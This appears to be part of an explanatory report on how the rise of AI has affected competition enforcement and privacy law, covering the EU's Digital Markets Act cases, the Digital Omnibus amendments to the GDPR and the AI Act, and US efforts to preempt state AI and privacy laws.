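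ChatGPT's classification as a search engine under the DSA doesn't make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the DMA. The two laws define a search engine similarly, but the DMA targets entrenched market power, which it presumes only when a service has met the user thresholds for three financial years. ChatGPT's search feature appeared only in late 2024. The Commission could name OpenAI a gatekeeper sooner after a market investigation, as it may do with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which don't meet the usual thresholds.

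The January 2026 proceedings aim to specify what existing duties require of Google. One concerns the Android features that Gemini uses and that rival AI services may need. The other concerns the data that Google must share with competing search engines, and whether chatbot providers can have it. Mehta had addressed the same two problems a few months earlier, but only after a lawsuit, a finding of illegal conduct and a remedies hearing. The Commission could start from duties that already applied.

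The DMA required the Commission to review the law by May 2026. In its 2025 consultation, the Commission asked separate questions about AI, including whether the rules could keep AI markets open. It can apply the existing categories itself, but adding generative AI to the list would require the European Parliament and the member states to agree.

The Commission also uses ordinary competition law, which has no fixed list of services. In October 2025 Meta announced it would bar companies whose main product is an AI chatbot from reaching customers through WhatsApp's business tools, while its own assistant stayed in the app. The Commission opened a case that December, and the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy in Italy. In February 2026 the Commission said it intended to order temporary measures of its own. Meta then offered rival chatbots access in Europe for a year,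 in return for a fee.

The DMA already covered WhatsApp, but it requires WhatsApp to open up to other messaging services, and a chatbot isn't one. This gap may explain the choice of the older law. Also in December 2025, the Commission opened a case on whether Google unfairly uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI products.

Older disputes continued alongside these, and in 2025 they led to three fines that did not depend on AI. In April the Commission issued the first fines under the DMA, fining Apple €500 million over its restrictions on app developers and Meta €200 million over how it asked users to consent to the use of their data. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law for favoring its own advertising services.

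### New market or new excuse?

The best evidence that AI revived competition policy comes from Europe, where it gave regulators a reason to use parts of the DMA they had not been using, including the rules on cloud computing. The WhatsApp case also changed a company's plans within months, although a fee can keep out small rivals almost as well as a ban. In the United States, extending Mehta's order to Gemini is a more solid achievement than the FTC's study, because Google has to obey the order. AI has also given private litigants new targets, as in the subscribers' lawsuit over the companies' coordinated slowdown.

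The payment ruling is the best evidence that AI weakened enforcement, since Mehta cited the rise of AI rivals as a reason for caution. A judge who expects new competitors may let a monopolist keep advantages that help it defeat them. But Mehta put the harm a ban would do to phone makers and browser developers first, so he might have allowed the payments even without AI.

American judges were also wary of breakups long before ChatGPT, as the 2001 Microsoft decision shows. In Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, the law professor William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, describes the upper ranks of the US judiciary as skeptical of antitrust and suggests that Mehta wrote with an appeal in mind. This skepticism explains the refusal to break up Google better than AI does, and it fits both Google cases. AI probably had little effect on breakups. It had more effect on the rules for how dominant companies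 must treat rivals, mostly by adding chatbots to the rivals they protect.

Federal enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, and monopoly trials against Amazon and Apple are still ahead, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Those trials concern online shopping and smartphones, where chatbots are less obvious substitutes than in search. If the judges in those cases also count on AI to bring competition, the argument that AI weakens enforcement will be much stronger.

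## Are earlier rules being weakened by fear of AI or by the wish to lead in it?

The judges in the Google cases cited AI as a reason for restraint but left the antitrust laws unchanged. Other officials have tried to change earlier laws. The European Commission wants to amend the GDPR, partly to make it easier for companies to train AI. In Washington, Republicans have tried to stop states from regulating AI, in terms broad enough to cover some older privacy and social media laws. Officials mostly say these efforts are meant to promote AI, which gives little support to the critics of 2023, who thought warnings of catastrophe put existing protections at risk.

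### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. One part amends the AI Act, and the other amends the GDPR and several laws on data, cookies and cybersecurity. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the measures could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It promises European AI companies better access to data, without lowering data protection standards. It does not mention the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for any change.

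| Subject | Commission's proposal | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data isn't personal for an organization that can't reasonably identify the person | Not law; member states oppose it |
| Training AI on personal data | The GDPR would say that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest" | Not law; member states support a reworded version |
| Sensitive data in AI training sets | A limited exception to the general ban on using such data | Not law; member states support an exception with safeguards |
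| Reporting data breaches | 96 hours instead of 72, and only for serious cases | Not law |
| High-risk duties in the AI Act | A delay of up to 16 months | Law since July 2026 |

The definition of personal data matters most, because it decides whether the GDPR applies. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key, and sends the records to a company that trains a diagnostic model. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft, includes the Commission's wording. Under that wording, the records would be personal data for the hospital but not for the company, provided the company had no reasonable means of identifying the patients. In principle, the company would have no GDPR duties for those records. The Commission would also have set technical criteria for applying the test.

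The Commission said this reflected a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which, according to IAPP (2026), confirmed that coded data can be personal data in some circumstances. In February 2026 the board of national data protection authorities and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions disagreed, saying that the change went against the court's case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also objected, PPC Land reports, that the Commission could use its technical criteria to redefine the scope of the law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) wanted lawmakers to drop the idea.

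The member states sided with the authorities. Ten days after the joint opinion, their working draft removed the new definition and asked the board to write guidelines instead. They kept this approach in their negotiating position of 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Supporters of reform were as unhappy as the privacy groups had been. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the member states had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, and that what remained depended on the same authorities that had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything."

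### Training AI on personal data

The proposal on AI training, Article 88c, would write into the GDPR that a company can rely on a legitimate interest, weighed against people's rights, to develop and run AI without asking for consent. The Commission's draft suggested safeguards such as an unconditional right to object. The authorities called the article unnecessary because the board had already accepted this legal basis in its December 2024 opinion.

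In April 2026 the member states rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the decision as final. In October the same governments accepted a reworded version. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the new text makes almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. It would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and messages they wrote decades ago. Max Schrems, who leads the privacy group, calls this "digital expropriation."

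White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes the same text as clarifying the legal basis and the need for safeguards. According to noyb, the safeguards only repeat duties already in the GDPR. If so, those duties would still bind AI companies, but a regulator would probably find it harder to argue that people's rights outweigh a company's interest. That would weaken people's protection, though less than "expropriation" implies.

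Between April and October, Ireland took over from Cyprus as chair of the member states' meetings, and noyb points out that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. The alarm over AI agents came in September, and noyb complains that governments gave AI companies this advantage while the companies' own leaders were warning about their products. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne defended the position, saying it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation." The alarm didn't stop governments from loosening the rule, but it wasn't their reason for doing so. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), expects the member states' position to cause controversy.

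Concern about present harms is one argument for loosening a privacy rule. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains that the proposed exception for sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity, would cover finding and correcting bias in AI systems. The exception would also cover sensitive data that remains in a training set because removing it would take disproportionate effort, and this part mainly helps developers.

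The Parliament has an equal say with the member states, and in late October it still had no agreed position, so negotiations between them couldn't begin. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site, scores the amendments by their effect on privacy and gives the Greens +17 and both the Socialists and The Left +12. The final text could therefore be stricter than the one noyb criticizes.

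### The AI Act loosened first

The AI Act half of the package became law in eight months. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the duties on AI used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Commission had justified the delay by saying companies needed the technical standards first.

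The same regulation made the AI Act stricter in one respect by banning "nudifier" tools and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists these prohibitions alongside lighter duties for some businesses. Lawmakers acted on a present harm that the Grok scandal had made obvious, even in a bill meant to help companies.

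So far, the wish for competitiveness has weakened the new AI law more than the older privacy law. A likely reason is that the AI law's high-risk duties hadn't begun, so nobody lost a protection they were already using, whereas the GDPR had eight years of case law and a network of authorities ready to defend it. The same package aimed to loosen both laws, which counts against the idea that AI rules grow at the expense of privacy rules.

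The Commission had already withdrawn its proposals for the AI Liability Directive and the ePrivacy Regulation in February 2025, citing lack of agreement on both. The directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped people harmed by AI to sue by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. People harmed by AI can still sue under national law, and updated EU rules on defective products, which expressly cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

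Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) see the withdrawal as part of a broader turn toward competitiveness in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* They count 62 mentions of innovation and six of citizens in the Commission's 25-page plan for AI that year. They also blame pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris on the day of the withdrawal, but the Commission had already written the decision into its plans for the year, so the speech can't explain it. Public demand doesn't explain the change either, since Helberger and colleagues' survey in six countries found that people did not favor deregulation.

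### Attempts to override state laws

Americans who want to promote AI have concentrated on preemption, meaning a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models and "automated decision systems". Many older rules concern automated decisions, including privacy laws in several states that let people opt out of profiling and some child safety laws that restrict the algorithms that choose what minors see.

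*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, concludes that early attempts at preemption would very likely have blocked existing state rules on social media. Preemption could also affect privacy law, since Hayden's list of state AI laws includes the profiling opt-outs in Connecticut's and Minnesota's privacy statutes. The House bill exempted laws that treat AI no differently from other technology, but a rule written specifically for automated profiling might not have qualified.

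Concern for the older laws helped defeat the moratorium proposed in the House. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version that exempted child safety laws unless they placed an undue burden on AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying Congress should first pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy framework. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed in early December.

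President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to sue states, threatened them with the loss of some broadband money, and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws. The planned law would exempt state AI laws on child safety and data centers, but not those on privacy. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so older privacy laws remained in force unless a court struck down part of one.

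The draft became the White House framework of March 2026. According to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026), the framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all. Most privacy laws govern how companies use personal data, so a ban limited to development would have left much of them unaffected. It might still have applied to clauses on training, such as the requirement in Connecticut's amended privacy act that companies say whether they use personal data to train large language models.

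| Proposal | Older state privacy laws | Older state child safety laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | At risk where they cover automated decisions | Social media rules probably blocked | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No exemption | Exempt from the planned federal law | In force, but can't cancel statutes |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Mostly outside a ban on regulating AI development | Exempt under the December order | Congress hasn't enacted it |
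| Blackburn's draft AI act, 2026 | States may pass stronger consumer protections | States may pass stronger child protections | Not introduced by April 2026 |

Over time, the proposals interfered less with child safety laws but added little protection for state privacy laws. The SECURE Data Act would directly override most of those privacy laws, whether or not they mention AI.

The administration mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. It also said that a "patchwork" of state laws threatened national security, and accused Democratic states of writing "woke" AI laws. The security argument reflects a fear of falling behind other countries, so it is a reason to promote AI. Hayden doubts that the patchwork exists. Of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, only 33, in 12 states, placed specific duties on companies that develop or use AI.

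Some Democrats and state officials also want to lead in AI. When Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI act in 2024, he asked legislators to rework it so that it would not "hamper development and expansion of new technologies," and said he would prefer a federal framework.

Rijo expects the Democrats' victory in November 2026 to stop Republicans from preempting state laws through Congress for at least two years. The victory won't produce a strict federal law either, because President Trump can veto bills and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will gain control of committees and a say over appointments to agencies such as the FTC. Rijo thinks state laws will most likely survive and multiply. But the Justice Department can continue to sue states under the 2025 order, so older privacy laws face more risk from the courts than from Congress.

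### Who sets the agenda?

If the wish to lead in AI is weakening older rules, the companies that benefit may have helped put that goal on the agenda. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examined this through 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and none of them then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

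Interviewers asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers take up, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. In most interviews, the experts worried that this influence would lead to weak rules or none, rather than to strict rules that shut out smaller rivals. This is what one would expect if promotion of AI were the main threat to regulation.

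The study is better evidence of what experts suspect than of what companies achieved. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers. Most experts didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They also said little about older rules. They named preventing harm as a goal of AI regulation in 15 interviews, but named privacy as a separate goal in only one.

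Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that AI debates about national security and infrastructure had "eclipsed" long-running fights over social media content and privacy. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said that AI had "effectively frozen actual progress on other tech issues," because Congress has limited capacity and was treating everything from child safety to data governance as an AI issue.

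Hoefer's remark is one of the clearest statements of crowding out by someone who works with Congress. But it is one lobbyist's impression, and "frozen" was too strong, since the House passed its child safety package five months later. For the dispute over fear, it matters more that Axios names security and infrastructure as the subjects taking over. Axios adds that the White House's desire to see AI companies succeed had also displaced discussion of how to regulate the most advanced models, so promotion was crowding out work on catastrophic risk as well as privacy.

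Axios also notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft still spent far more on lobbying than the newer AI companies. Those five firms have wanted weaker or more uniform privacy and platform rules for years, and AI gives them a new argument. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, listed a national privacy standard among its 2026 priorities, and Axios thought the growth of state AI laws had made that old request more urgent.

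### Was reform due anyway?

Supporters of the EU's changes can argue that AI was only one of several reasons for them. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) traces the Omnibus to a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, which warned that complex laws were stifling growth. The Omnibus also followed several public consultations by the Commission. Much of it is unrelated to AI, including measures to reduce cookie banners, strengthen protection of trade secrets and create a single place to report cyberattacks. It was the seventh in a series of "omnibus" packages meant to cut administrative work by at least 25%.

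In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon accepts that European rules have grown more complex faster than they have delivered value, but thinks that most of the Commission's proposals would undermine its own aims. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, told reporters that the GDPR changes were meant to preserve the law while answering calls to clarify and simplify it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025). Another cause, according to PYMNTS, was that the Trump administration had pressed the Commission in trade talks to remove digital rules the administration considered too restrictive.

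The case is similar in the United States. Rijo writes that technology and advertising companies had wanted for a decade to replace state privacy laws with a single federal standard. A federal privacy bill introduced in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, would have overridden most of those laws. AI extended this existing demand for preemption to a new group of laws and brought it strong support in the White House.

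Without AI, however, the Commission would have had no reason to write Article 88c or the exception for sensitive data in training sets. AI only partly explains the new definition of personal data, because companies in many industries want to use coded data and the court ruling gave the Commission a separate reason to revisit the definition. Europe would probably have simplified some of its digital rules anyway, but the wish to compete in AI probably determined which privacy rules it reopened.

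It is also doubtful that loosening those rules would help Europe compete. noyb argues that it would mainly benefit the American companies that already hold the most data. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue more broadly in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* that subsidies and deregulation can't fix a market in which European AI companies depend on American ones for computing power and customers. If they are right, the EU could give up some privacy protection and gain little in return.

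### AI and the demand for older rules

Kaltheuner and Saari want Europe to make the AI market more open and competitive, partly by requiring systems to work together so that customers can switch suppliers. The EU already pursues these aims through the Digital Markets Act. Here the wish for a strong European AI industry is a reason to use competition rules more, so efforts to promote AI don't always favor deregulation.

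The American elections show a different source of demand for regulation. Marwick reports that many winning candidates campaigned against large technology companies. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Annie Andrews, elected senator for South Carolina, both called for a moratorium on data centers. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored the state's AI act, won a Republican-held House seat. Voters in several places approved ballot measures restricting data centers by large margins.

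Marwick thinks data centers give people a visible target for their objections to the power of technology companies, and wants the new majority to use that support for older causes. Marwick asked scholars and policy experts what they wanted, and their answers included limits on the data companies collect, a stronger version of the 1974 law on federal agencies' use of personal data, and rules that make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. Many thought a comprehensive privacy law should be a top priority. Most of these proposals predate ChatGPT, which makes them good candidates for revival.

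Demand for these older laws is less certain than the election results suggest. People who vote against a data center may be worried about their electricity bills or water supply and have no opinion on privacy. The wish list came from experts, not voters. But the campaigns put politicians in office who are already critical of technology companies, and privacy bills have often failed for lack of such allies. Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation, so Marwick expects many of these ideas to have a better chance in the states.
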